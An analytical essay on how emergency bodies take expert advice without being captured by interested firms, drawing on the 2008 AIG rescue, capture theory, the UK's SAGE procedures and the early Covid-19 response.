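# Technical experts in emergency decision bodies: advice without capture, from SAGE to AI

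## Why emergency bodies depend on experts who have a stake

When a bank is about to fail, a virus is spreading or a well is leaking oil, a small group of ministers or officials usually decides what to do, and most of them are not specialists in the matter. Such a group, called an emergency body, has the authority to decide on the response or direct access to someone who does. It needs technical advice within hours or days, and the people best able to give it often work for firms that the decision will help or hurt.

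In September 2008, US officials relied on experts with a stake in the rescue of American International Group (AIG), a very large insurer. AIG had sold contracts that paid out if mortgage securities defaulted, and it could no longer meet its customers' demands for cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked two banks, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, to organise a private rescue. A day later, on 16 September, it abandoned that plan and committed $85 billion of public money. *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), by the Congressional Oversight Panel, Congress's watchdog for the bailouts, found that the two banks had "severe conflicts of interest" because they would have been among the largest beneficiaries of a taxpayer rescue. Yet it is hard to think of anyone without a stake who could have valued AIG's business overnight.

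### A small group, with the knowledge outside it

In the UK, ministers and officials coordinate the central response to an emergency in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR). The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes anew for each emergency, gives them scientific advice. Such groups are small because somebody has to be able to give orders or commit money the same day, and every extra member takes time to brief. In a bank run, a leak about the meeting can also make the emergency worse.

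An emergency body is too small to contain all the knowledge it needs. Emergencies differ so much that a government with its own specialists for every kind would be paying most of them to wait. The body also needs private information, such as what a firm owes or what its instruments showed last night.

In young industries, even the general expertise is largely within the firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) observes that agencies without the expertise to regulate a new technology have to turn to the industry's own experts. It treats this as one reason to pass fewer technology-specific laws, but that doesn't help a body already facing an emergency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. The staff of developers, the companies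 that train the most capable models, are therefore the obvious people to call if one of those models causes an emergency.

### Facts, interpretation, options, choice

"Advice" covers several jobs. Suppose a gas pipeline ruptures near a town. The operator's engineers supply facts, such as the pressure in the line and the position of the valves, and interpret them to judge whether a second rupture is likely. Somebody then sets out the options, which are to shut the line, lower the pressure or evacuate the nearest streets. Finally, somebody has to choose between them. Engineers have no special standing to decide whether leaving a whole city without heating for a night is worse than a small risk of death for a few hundred people.

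The operator loses money for every hour the line is shut, and this matters differently for each job. Its engineers could misstate the pressure, but a gauge reading is either right or wrong, and an inquiry can find out later. Interpretation gives more room, because two honest engineers may disagree about the second rupture, and a lean towards the employer looks just like professional judgment. The list of options may be the easiest thing to steer, since nobody has to rebut an option that nobody has mentioned. (The Federal Reserve and the Treasury later described the AIG decision as a "binary choice"; the Congressional Oversight Panel thought there had been other options.)

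Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from science policy between issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the choice towards a policy they already favour, and honest brokers, who bring evidence that widens the choice. A person can be an excellent source of facts and still be an issue advocate about options, so it isn't enough for a body to ask whether an expert is trustworthy.

In practice, the four jobs get mixed together because one person in a hurry does several of them at once. An expert who says "We can't shut the line" might be reporting a jammed valve, forecasting pressure elsewhere, or judging that the city's heating matters more.

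### What capture is

Capture means that a public body's decisions come to serve the firms they concern instead of the public, with or without corrupt intent. Suspicion of it goes back at least to 1892, when the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public clamour for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways had captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted.

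The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their own benefit. Industries want things from the state that they cannot get in the market, and Stigler lists cash subsidies, barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and legally enforced price-fixing. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served a single railway station, and so did not compete with trains, but only 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more. Across the states, limits were looser where farms had many trucks and where long railway hauls made trucks less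 of a threat. They were also looser where the roads were better, as they would be if regulators were serving only the public.

Hardly anyone now discusses regulatory capture without mentioning Stigler's article, but the article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The article also claims too much. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, with the line about industries acquiring regulation as the main example. Later writers have mostly kept Stigler's suspicion that regulation serves the regulated industry, but have looked for other ways this could happen.

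### Three routes

The first route to capture is through money and careers. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, summarizes the traditional account, in which an agency may depend on the firms it regulates for funding, firms may back legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded partly by fees from the savings institutions it oversaw, seems to have attracted them by promising lax supervision.

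A second route to capture is informational dependence, which requires no greed. It arises when a decision maker's only source of knowledge on a question is the party with a stake in the answer. *Agency Hygiene* (Bagley, 2010) describes agencies that act in good faith and still take part in capture, because they rely on what the affected firms tell them and cannot review it sceptically. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes officials who cannot check what firms tell them because they receive too much information. US law obliges an agency to consider everything that anyone submits about a proposed rule, so a well-funded party can bury the staff in letters, technical memoranda and petitions. Poorer groups drop out because they cannot keep up with the record, and the well-funded party wins by wearing them down, without persuading anyone. Wagner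 adds that this works even on officials who are determined to resist, and can happen when no one is trying to manipulate anything.

Kwak adds a third route, cultural capture, in which officials come to see problems as the industry does through shared background, status and contact. In Kwak's account, people give more weight to the views of those they regard as their own kind, those they look up to, and those they know socially. Laboratory experiments support these general tendencies. In one, people gave more money to members of their own group even though the groups were meaningless. In another, players offered more to "stars" of a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect handed out the stars at random. Neither experiment studied bank supervision, but Kwak tells a story that is closer to it. In 2010, staff setting up the new US consumer finance agency visited a large bank, where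 an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you."

### How anyone would know

Advice that suits a firm may also be correct. A bank that urges the rescue of another bank will profit from the rescue, but the rescue may still prevent a depression. A benefit to the industry is therefore very weak evidence of capture, and Carpenter and Moss call it "deeply insufficient" as proof. They ask an accuser to first define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong. The accuser should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it.

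Few accusations of capture can be proved. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in California in 2010, critics attacked the federal pipeline safety agency, whose enforcement had drawn criticism for years. Bagley notes that the industry might have captured the agency, but that the agency might also have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff, or the public might be unwilling to pay for pipelines that never explode. For Bagley, the key question is whether the agency would have done its job more zealously without undue pressure from the firms, and in most cases that is hard to answer. Kwak argues that the bad results of deregulation before 2008 do not prove that the policies were bad, since many of them fell within the range of what reasonable people then believed to be good for the public. Kwak also accepts, and repeats in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that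 in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture is hard to apply to emergencies for two reasons. It requires a consistent or repeated pull towards industry, but an emergency body may take only one decision of its kind, which leaves no pattern to examine. It also requires intent, which rules out much of what Bagley and Wagner describe. Requiring intent is sensible before accusing anyone, but it is less useful for deciding how to run the body, because the public is no better off if the people who misled its representatives were sincere. For a single urgent decision, narrower questions can usually be answered: whether the body had a second source for the facts that mattered, who drew up the options, and who was in the room at the end.

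Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or wholly replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If so, signs of industry influence on an emergency body are a reason to fix how it takes advice, but seldom a reason to remove the experts.

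### What urgency changes

Ordinary rule-making in the US is slow and open. An agency publishes a proposal and anyone may comment, so rivals and outsiders can answer a firm's claims. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal requests about AI and found that, for comments of a given length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture AI policy through the volume of information it submits. This is mildly reassuring about the ordinary process, but an emergency body can miss such outside evidence because it has no comment period and hears mainly from the people it thinks to call.

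Those people tend to be few and similar in outlook. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, everyone involved in the AIG rescue had the perspective of either a banker or a banking regulator. Urgency probably also strengthens the cultural route to capture. Kwak notes that status has the most influence where people find it hard to learn about a matter themselves. An official with three hours to decide is in that position on nearly every question.

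Officials also gain discretion in an emergency. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) examines share prices after the news in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, would become Treasury Secretary. Shares in financial firms with connections to Geithner gained about 6% more than otherwise expected after the first full day of trading, and about 12% more after ten days. They fell back when tax problems threatened the appointment. In VoxEU, the researchers explain that investors could reasonably expect officials to act immediately, with limited oversight, and to rely on a small circle of people they already trusted. The price changes reflect investors' expectations and are not evidence that anyone received a favour. Still, investors with money at risk thought access to the decision maker was worth a good deal more in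 a crisis.

Emergencies also loosen safeguards on purchasing and ethics, often legally. From 2008 to 2010 the regional Federal Reserve Banks, chiefly New York's, awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million to outside firms that helped with their emergency work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that they had awarded most of these without competition, including eight of the ten largest, mainly because of the urgency. The awards followed the New York Fed's own policy. GAO recommended that the banks still seek as much competition as practicable in an emergency, and that uncompeted contracts last no longer than the emergency itself. In later testimony, GAO said the New York Fed had taken steps to manage conflicts of interest among its staff, directors and contractors, but could strengthen its rules. Urgency puts pressure on conflict rules too. An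 official can obtain a waiver, which is permission to act in a matter despite a conflict, and the case for granting one is strongest when the person seems irreplaceable and the decision is urgent.

An emergency body that excludes everyone with a stake can end up deciding about a system that nobody in the room has ever operated. If it includes them, they can move, almost unnoticed, from reporting the facts to making the decision. An inquiry can name the people who benefited from that mistake. The harm from excluding experts is harder to see afterwards, because nobody can say for certain what they would have told the meeting.

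## How SAGE turns expert knowledge into advice for ministers

SAGE's experts and the ministers in COBR meet separately, and one person, usually the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA), carries the advice between them. SAGE's web page, *About us*, states that the group does not make decisions or set policy. The separation should make it harder for experts to move from reporting facts to making the decision. How well it works depends on who picks the experts, who writes up their conclusions and who speaks for them, and the GCSA has a large say in all three.

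### From the fire to the briefing

If a fire at a chemical works sent smoke over two cities, ministers would need to know whether to keep people indoors or evacuate them. The company that ran the works might be the only one that knew what was burning. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (December 2024) describes how SAGE answers such questions, though officials may adapt the process to the emergency.

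The question may never reach SAGE. Local responders handle most emergencies themselves, with a local science cell if they want one, and the UK Health Security Agency runs an arrangement for immediate advice on unknown contaminants. If the fire is bad enough, the Prime Minister's Office consults the Cabinet Office and the department in charge, then decides whether to activate COBR. Only COBR can activate SAGE, so the people who must act on the advice also decide whether to ask for it.

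The GCSA may call a "precautionary SAGE" when a risk is growing but has not yet led to a COBR meeting. The government lists three so far: on Zika in 2016, on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, and on avian flu in the United States in 2024. The UK government's *Enhanced SAGE Guidance*, the predecessor of the 2024 document, did not provide for this in its rules on activation, so the practice seems to predate the rule. A precautionary SAGE lets a scientist raise a question that no minister has asked, but if COBR is not meeting, there may be nobody waiting for the answer.

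Once COBR has activated SAGE, a secretariat finds the participants and plans the work. The Government Office for Science, the GCSA's own office, normally provides the secretariat. Under earlier guidance, the lead department provided it if there was a clear one. The secretariat is supposed to keep SAGE focused on what decision makers need to know, which gives it considerable influence over the questions SAGE considers. "Is the smoke toxic?" would call for different specialists than "Is it safer to stay in or to leave?"

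SAGE can then give parts of the work to sub-groups. One might model the smoke plume while another works out how the smoke affects lungs. An existing advisory committee can become a sub-group, serve as SAGE itself if it covers everything needed, or remain separate but in contact where its independence matters. Each sub-group has a chair, though the guidance does not specify who appoints them. It also sends at least one person to SAGE's meetings to report between the two groups.

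SAGE reviews its sub-groups' work where possible, and seeks outside scrutiny if necessary and if time allows. This is weaker than peer review at a scientific journal, where the reviewers are usually outsiders who work on the same problems. SAGE's reviewers are part of the same effort as the people they review, and they include the plume modellers' own representative. Toxicologists and doctors can challenge the modellers, but there may be no second plume modeller to check the work. The check is probably weakest on the narrowest questions, where a company's employee is most likely to be the only specialist.

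SAGE should also tell ministers how far its experts agree, and the guidance offers a rough scale for this (all, the majority, most, some or few). It should explain where and why they differ, how uncertain they are, and where the uncertainty comes from. This is a better standard than the "cross-disciplinary consensus view" described on SAGE's web page. For example, a minister who may have to evacuate a city because of smoke needs to know if two chemists disagree with the rest because the company has not confirmed what was in one of its sheds. A consensus statement that the smoke will probably clear by morning would leave out that disagreement.

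The chair, usually the GCSA, clears SAGE's papers and so has the final say on how they describe disagreements. The chair also clears the minutes for technical accuracy, which members did under the earlier guidance. This change may simply save time, but it removes dissenters' formal chance to correct the record.

The GCSA then usually presents the advice to ministers, and should be able to explain the full range of SAGE's views, including those from outside their own field. The GCSA's discretion is hard to police at this point. A short briefing cannot include every caveat from a long meeting, and ministers are likely to remember whatever was said with the most conviction.

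SAGE can help develop options for ministers, but it doesn't make the final choice. It can write papers setting out possible technical solutions with their pros and cons, and it can assess options that others have proposed. COBR's policy cell then combines this with legal, logistical and other advice. Patrick Vallance, GCSA from 2018 to 2023, told MPs during the pandemic that decisions were "informed by science", not led by it. According to Research Professional News' *CSA tells select committee that Sage provides evidence-based advice*, he described SAGE's output as a small range of options, which means others have narrowed the choice before ministers make it.

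### Who gets a seat

SAGE has no standing membership, so the people who attend change from meeting to meeting. The current guidance calls them "participants", where the earlier guidance called them "members". For risks that the government has foreseen, the lead department and the Government Office for Science should have a list of likely participants ready. For other risks, the secretariat has to find people when the emergency happens. In both cases, the GCSA has final approval of everyone who attends, as the UK government (2026) confirmed in its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

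The best of the selection rules is that SAGE should include "the most appropriate, rather than the most accessible experts". This discourages hurried officials from simply calling people they already know. Share prices after the news of Geithner's appointment reflected a similar worry, that officials in a crisis rely on a small circle they already trust. The guidance then weakens the rule a little by defining appropriate experts as those best placed to give "trusted, well-respected" advice. Reputation is a reasonable substitute for quality when nobody has time to check, but it also favours established people, who were the easiest to think of anyway. Other rules encourage a broader choice. SAGE should draw on a wide range of specialities from inside and outside government, and it should not rely too heavily on any one expert, who may be ill, busy or worn out.

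The guidance counts industry among the external sources of advice, and the secretariat should use existing networks that include industry experts. An annex lists site operators and regulators as the sources of information about a particular site, and water companies among the sources on England's public water supply. So the chemical company's engineers are supposed to be among the sources, which is sensible because they may be the only people who know what was in the sheds.

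The guidance does not distinguish between an engineer who answers questions about the site and one who stays for the discussion of whether people should leave their homes. SAGE does have a lesser status, observer, which it offers to advisers from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. The GCSA decides, after consulting them, whether they observe or participate. The guidance has no comparable arrangement for firms.

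When intelligence bears on the question, only participants with security clearance see it in full. They agree with COBR's intelligence cell how much to share with the others, so the best-qualified expert may have only part of it.

### An engineer from the company that had the fire

A SAGE participant can work for the firm whose accident SAGE is discussing, and the guidance contains no rule for this situation. The closest provision, in an annex, is that the chair should ensure SAGE follows the UK government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) as far as is practicable. SAGE may be able to follow little of the code, because it has no formal membership and so is not a full advisory committee.

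The code requires members to declare their interests regularly, including research funding and the financial interests of close family, and the secretariat should publish the declarations. The test is whether the public would reasonably think that an interest might influence the member. Members should withdraw from discussing any matter on which they may have a conflict, and the minutes should record their withdrawal. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and should make clear when they are giving an organisation's view.

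Much of the code fits SAGE badly. It was written for people who apply for a post and serve a term, whereas a SAGE participant may get a call on Sunday for a meeting on Monday. Applied literally, the rule on withdrawal would require a company's engineer to leave just when the discussion turned to the company's chemicals. The code encourages committees to use industry's expertise while protecting their independence from private interests, and suggests asking the department's public bodies team how to handle conflicts, but that is of limited use in the middle of the night. It also advises against making government officials members, because of the conflict of interest and the damage to perceived independence, yet SAGE's core participants are government advisers.

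Some of the code would transfer easily. Asking participants to declare their interests as they join takes a few minutes, and so does asking an engineer to say "this is the company's position" when it is. Where a committee cannot follow part of the code, the secretariat should record why. If SAGE did this, others could at least see its reasons. On publishing interests, practice has moved ahead of the written guidance. *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, a BMJ investigation, found late in 2020 that the government was still not publishing SAGE members' financial interests. The government later published a register, but the 2024 guidance does not require one for the next emergency.

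### The chief scientific adviser

With so few written rules, a lot depends on SAGE's chair, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA). According to a witness statement to the Covid-19 Inquiry by Wainwright (2023), then director of the Government Office for Science, the GCSA ranks with the permanent secretaries, the most senior officials in Whitehall departments, and reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service. The GCSA advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on science and leads a profession of more than 10,000 government scientists and engineers.

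The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the government chief scientific adviser is usually a leading scientist from outside government, and that no statute creates the role or defines its scope. The Prime Minister appoints the adviser. Angela McLean, who took over in April 2023, had been chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence.

The GCSA is thus a civil servant with a scientist's reputation, and the two roles sometimes conflict. Wainwright gives one of the office's missions as science advice that can "speak truth to power", yet the GCSA owes the job to the Prime Minister and has no legal protection for the role. An independent academic might be blunter but would probably not attend COBR. The GCSA's rank brings access to COBR and enough familiarity with government to know how a minister can use a statement about confidence intervals. The GCSA also translates in the other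 direction, turning questions such as "What should we do about the smoke?" into ones scientists can answer.

The GCSA can draw on a network of departmental chief scientific advisers. Most departments have one, usually appointed from academia or industry for a fixed term, and these advisers normally meet the GCSA every week. The GCSA cannot give them orders, because their departments employ them, but can call them to find a specialist in pipe corrosion by the afternoon, or to check a company's claim with someone who gains nothing from the answer. The second use may be more valuable to an emergency body worried about informational dependence, and it works only because the relationships exist before the emergency.

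The GCSA is also a gatekeeper, who normally approves attendees, clears papers and minutes, and briefs ministers. In an emergency with a large public health component, the Chief Medical Officer may co-chair SAGE, which spreads these powers a little.

### One trusted channel

A single channel gives ministers one account of the science instead of a series of experts with partial views, and it lets the experts argue with people who can follow their arguments. It also makes lobbying harder. A company that wants ministers to think the smoke is harmless has to get that claim past a group of toxicologists, which is harder than reaching a minister's private office.

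If SAGE gets something wrong or the GCSA leaves something out, ministers may have no other advice to compare it with. A single channel can also make an interested party's claim look like independent advice. Suppose the company estimates that the burning shed held twenty tonnes of solvent, nobody else can check, and SAGE builds its model on that figure. The result then reaches COBR as SAGE's scientific advice, perhaps without the company's name, and ministers would depend on the company without knowing it. A requirement to report uncertainty helps only if the report includes where the crucial numbers came from and who stood to gain from them.

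In principle, ministers have other sources of advice. Wainwright stresses that departments and agencies have their own scientific advisers, in addition to SAGE and the GCSA. Under the guidance, no single strand of advice should be the sole basis for a decision. The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* also say that a minister inclined to reject an advisory committee's advice should normally meet its chair first. This helps protect good advice from hasty rejection, but does little to help a minister who believes bad advice.

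The Treasury remains responsible for economic advice, working with other departments and outside experts, and the policy cell combines that advice with the science. So SAGE can estimate how many people the smoke would harm if they stayed, while others estimate the cost of shutting two cities for a week. This separation keeps scientists from quietly weighing lives against money, which is a job for ministers. It also means that no single group of experts sees the whole problem, and that one kind of advice can be published more openly than the other. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in such emergencies. In its reply, the government made a specific commitment about SAGE's minutes and papers but not about the Treasury's.

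### The complaints of 2011

In March 2011, before most people had heard of SAGE, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on the use of scientific advice in emergencies, having examined swine flu, the 2010 volcanic ash cloud, space weather and cyber attacks. *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (UK Parliament, 2011) summarises the main findings. Government used science well enough once an emergency had begun, but often sought it only then. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA) was detached from the National Risk Assessment, in which the Cabinet Office works out what might go wrong, and officials had dropped the risk of a natural disaster disrupting aviation a year before the ash arrived.

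The committee also found SAGE "unnecessarily secretive". Outsiders had trouble learning who was on it or how it worked, and the committee did not think an emergency entitled the group to operate as it pleased. PharmaTimes' *Swine flu* quotes the report's criticism that this secrecy was "closing doors to the wider scientific community". This matters because outside scientists need to see the advice to point out mistakes in it.

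Andrew Miller, the committee's chair, raised a different problem in a debate that September, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011). The government's "reasonable worst case" for pandemic flu assumed that 2% of those infected would die, as in 1918. The committee heard that the health service could not possibly plan for bird flu's much higher fatality rate, so planners used 2%. The committee was concerned that this figure owed more to decisions about how much to spend on planning than to the best evidence. As far as the debate shows, no company was involved, so advisers with no commercial stake can still drift towards an answer that the government is able to use.

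Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister, said in the same debate that the government had accepted most of the committee's conclusions and had put the membership, minutes and main papers of the three recent SAGEs online. He said an independent group of scientists would advise on the risk assessment in time for 2012, and guidance on how SAGE should operate would follow.

The guidance that followed partly addressed the complaint about secrecy. It stated that the government should publish the evidence behind decisions, but that the best time to do so was often after the emergency. That helps historians and inquiries but is too late to correct the advice. Vallance later called the lack of openness at the start of the pandemic "definitely a mistake" (Research Professional News, *Questions raised over transparency and next steps for Scientific Advisory Group*). The 2024 guidance no longer recommends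 waiting and provides for publication "as and when appropriate". In 2026 the government said that it would try to publish as soon as practicable, while keeping the right to hold back advice whose release could do harm. This is an improvement, but the officials whose advice is in question still decide when publication is appropriate.

### The plans of March 2026

In November 2025 the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, among other things, a register of experts willing to serve in different kinds of emergency, which the government would refresh regularly through open calls for applications. The Government Office for Science already keeps a register. In the government's response of March 2026, it committed to refreshing the register and revising its selection process during 2026 to include more people from different disciplines, institutions and backgrounds.

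The response was more cautious about open calls. It described them as a longer-term ambition that could range from a general invitation to a targeted search for one missing speciality, and it raised concerns about the number of applicants and the work of assessing them. Those concerns are fair, since a register of thousands is not much use when advice is needed urgently. But an open call is the only one of these measures that would reach experts nobody in government has thought of. A targeted call for specialists who could check an industry's claims without working for it might be a good place to start.

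The inquiry also asked for standard terms of appointment, with pay for people whose service takes them away from their jobs. SAGE runs largely on goodwill, and the current guidance covers little beyond personal expenses. During the pandemic the government paid some universities to cover the teaching of academics who were serving, according to its *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*. It now plans to revise the terms by 2027 and to write guidance on when it might compensate universities, other institutions and private companies whose staff contribute extensively over a long emergency.

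Unpaid service favours firms with a large stake in the decision, because they will readily lend their best people for free. A small consultancy that understands the same technology but has no stake in the outcome may be unable to spare anyone for three months. Paying companies for their staff's time would therefore help most in recruiting the experts an emergency body has most trouble getting, even though it may seem to invite capture. This depends on the money going to those experts and not to firms that would have lent staff anyway.

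The response requires any payments to be transparent and to uphold SAGE's integrity and independence. The new terms are to cover each participant's role, time commitment, pay, support and security. The inquiry's list did not include a duty to declare interests, and the government did not add one.

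## How scientific advice narrowed decisions in Covid-19

Until mid-March 2020, the UK government planned to slow the new coronavirus without stopping it. Ministers and their scientists thought restrictions short of a lockdown, introduced at the right moments, would produce a wave of infections over the summer that hospitals could manage. On 23 March the government told everyone to stay at home. Patrick Vallance, who chaired SAGE as the government's chief scientific adviser, later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply such measures with precision, the BBC reported.

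The scientific advice system gave ministers too few options during the pandemic, but it is hard to blame greed for this. The Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions in the pandemic, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), devoted a long chapter to scientific advice and traced none of the advice's faults to commercial interests. Most of the outside advisers worked unpaid.

### January to March 2020

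Vallance called a precautionary SAGE meeting on 22 January, with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, as co-chair. By 3 February SPI-M-O, the government's epidemic modelling group, which reported to SAGE, had written a statement on interventions "to delay the spread" of a UK outbreak, according to a document list from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Delay was a reasonable aim for a government that doubted it could keep the virus out, but studying how to delay an epidemic doesn't establish whether it could be stopped.

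Ministers did little in February. They had clear advice that up to 80% of the population would catch the virus in the worst case, but Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, did not chair COBR until 2 March, as The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, noted. Johnson later admitted that "we were far too complacent" in January and February, in a statement that Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice (2023) quoted to the inquiry.

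In its *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, SPI-M-O judged sustained transmission in the UK likely. The modellers warned that day of more than 500,000 deaths, according to a Reuters investigation published in Eastern Eye as *Johnson listened to his scientists*. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told Reuters it had been clear from the beginning that the health service would not cope with only limited interventions. Edmunds also worried about causing unnecessary panic, according to Dawn's *UK PM Johnson listened to his scientists about coronavirus*.

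So ministers had alarming numbers, but much less advice on what it would take to avoid them. According to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020), SAGE agreed on 5 March that closing schools would do less to flatten the epidemic than other options, and that "cocooning" older and vulnerable people could start later than other measures. It also asked modellers at Imperial College London to compare, by the next day, triggers and timings for national and regional restrictions. SAGE was discussing which measures to use and when, which makes sense only if you know roughly how far the epidemic has got and how fast it is moving.

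Containment, the policy of tracing and isolating each case, had failed by 12 March, but SAGE's experts did not know how widely the virus had spread, so they did not advise abandoning it. Pym, the BBC's health editor, reported the inquiry's finding that Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment, and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization had accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry called this the wrong approach.

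The doubling time, the number of days in which cases double, did most to change minds. Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that SAGE had changed its advice in mid-March, when the modellers saw cases doubling every three days instead of every six or seven and realised that the epidemic was further along than they had thought. The change was probably less tidy, because a paper on London that Whitty sent Johnson on 18 March still assumed doubling every five to six days, according to extracts published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). London had 800 intensive care beds and Covid patients already filled more than 100 of them, so the paper projected that the beds would run out in 15 days, or three doublings of five days each. With a doubling time of three days, they would have run out in nine days.

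Two days later, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) put the doubling time for intensive care cases at three to five days. The modellers thought it very likely that London would run out of capacity by the end of the month even if the government acted that day, because new measures would take two to three weeks to affect intensive care admissions. This delay made the original plan unworkable. Over 15 days, cases multiply by eight if they double every five days and by 32 if they double every three. Nobody can time a restriction to the right week with that much uncertainty about the next fortnight. Even on 23 March, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), SAGE was still asking experts to work out how to measure the true infection rate.

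The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if lockdown had begun a week earlier. In *Module 2 Report*, a statement on the findings, Hallett went further and suggested that a lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the voluntary measures of 16 March had come sooner. The 23,000 figure comes from a model, and the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented its modelling, according to the inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of the delay's effect.

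In a hearing transcribed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), lawyers for bereaved families rejected the idea that the state of the epidemic in early March 2020 came as a surprise. They have a point, because a wrong doubling time does far less harm when a government has already decided what it will do if things go badly.

### The experts officials already knew

Vallance and Whitty worked with SAGE's secretariat to choose the first participants, looking for people who had modelled epidemics or worked on earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance conceded to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that there was a tendency to pick people who were already known. James Rubin, a psychologist at King's College London, told the inquiry (2023) that he thought he was at the first meeting partly because he had taken part in earlier SAGE exercises and Vallance knew of him.

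SAGE had a behavioural scientist from the start, but his subject was not linked to the modelling. Epidemic models at the time usually treated people's behaviour as constant unless the government imposed a measure, whereas people actually changed what they did, often unpredictably. The behavioural subgroup, SPI-B, might have helped, but Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, told the inquiry that links between the two groups were initially "non-existent". Separate behavioural teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street were also giving advice. Hallett found that this left nobody clearly accountable for ideas such as "behavioural fatigue", the claim that people would soon tire of restrictions, which was an argument against starting them too early.

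The range was narrow even within modelling. Leon Danon, a modeller from Bristol, said that teams from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated SPI-M-O, which made its advice less robust. Both teams were excellent, and in January nobody had time for a systematic search for others. But two groups that have sat on the same committees for years are likely to share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear.

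### One agreed view

SAGE's minutes, its official written output, set out a consensus. This followed a recommendation in Deirdre Hine's review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic that governments receive a single, rounded statement of scientific advice. During Covid-19, the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident SAGE was in a conclusion.

Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that a single view gives policymakers too few options and so steers them towards one course of action. The advisers who wrote the consensus were not promoting a policy. In the terms Tran and colleagues borrow from science policy, they may all have been honest brokers, but their document could still narrow the choice as an advocate's would.

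Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that he and Vallance also described the range of opinion to ministers in person and officials could watch the debate at SAGE. These are real safeguards for the people present, but they are less useful to a minister who reads the minutes the next day. Hallett also doubted whether the officials who had heard the debate felt able to challenge the written version.

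Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, made the best case for consensus. He argued that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person's judgment. That seems right, especially with Johnson, who Vallance noted in July 2020 struggled with the whole concept of doubling times. But advisers can give ministers an agreed central view and also say how sure they are and what would change their minds. Whitty said SAGE should have graded its confidence from the beginning.

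### The question nobody asked

In the early months, most requests to SAGE came from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that supported COBR. Some were too vague to answer, and others required more detail than the evidence could support. Vallance recalled that requests to model very specific scenarios overwhelmed SPI-M-O.

In February, no one asked the modellers what it would take to make the epidemic shrink, or how much that would cost. By mid-March, SAGE had asked them which interventions, used continuously or on and off, would enable the NHS to meet demand, according to extracts from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. This was a sensible question, but it assumed that the aim was to keep the epidemic within hospital capacity. Asking in February how to shrink the epidemic would have required the modellers to study a lockdown while there was still time to prepare one.

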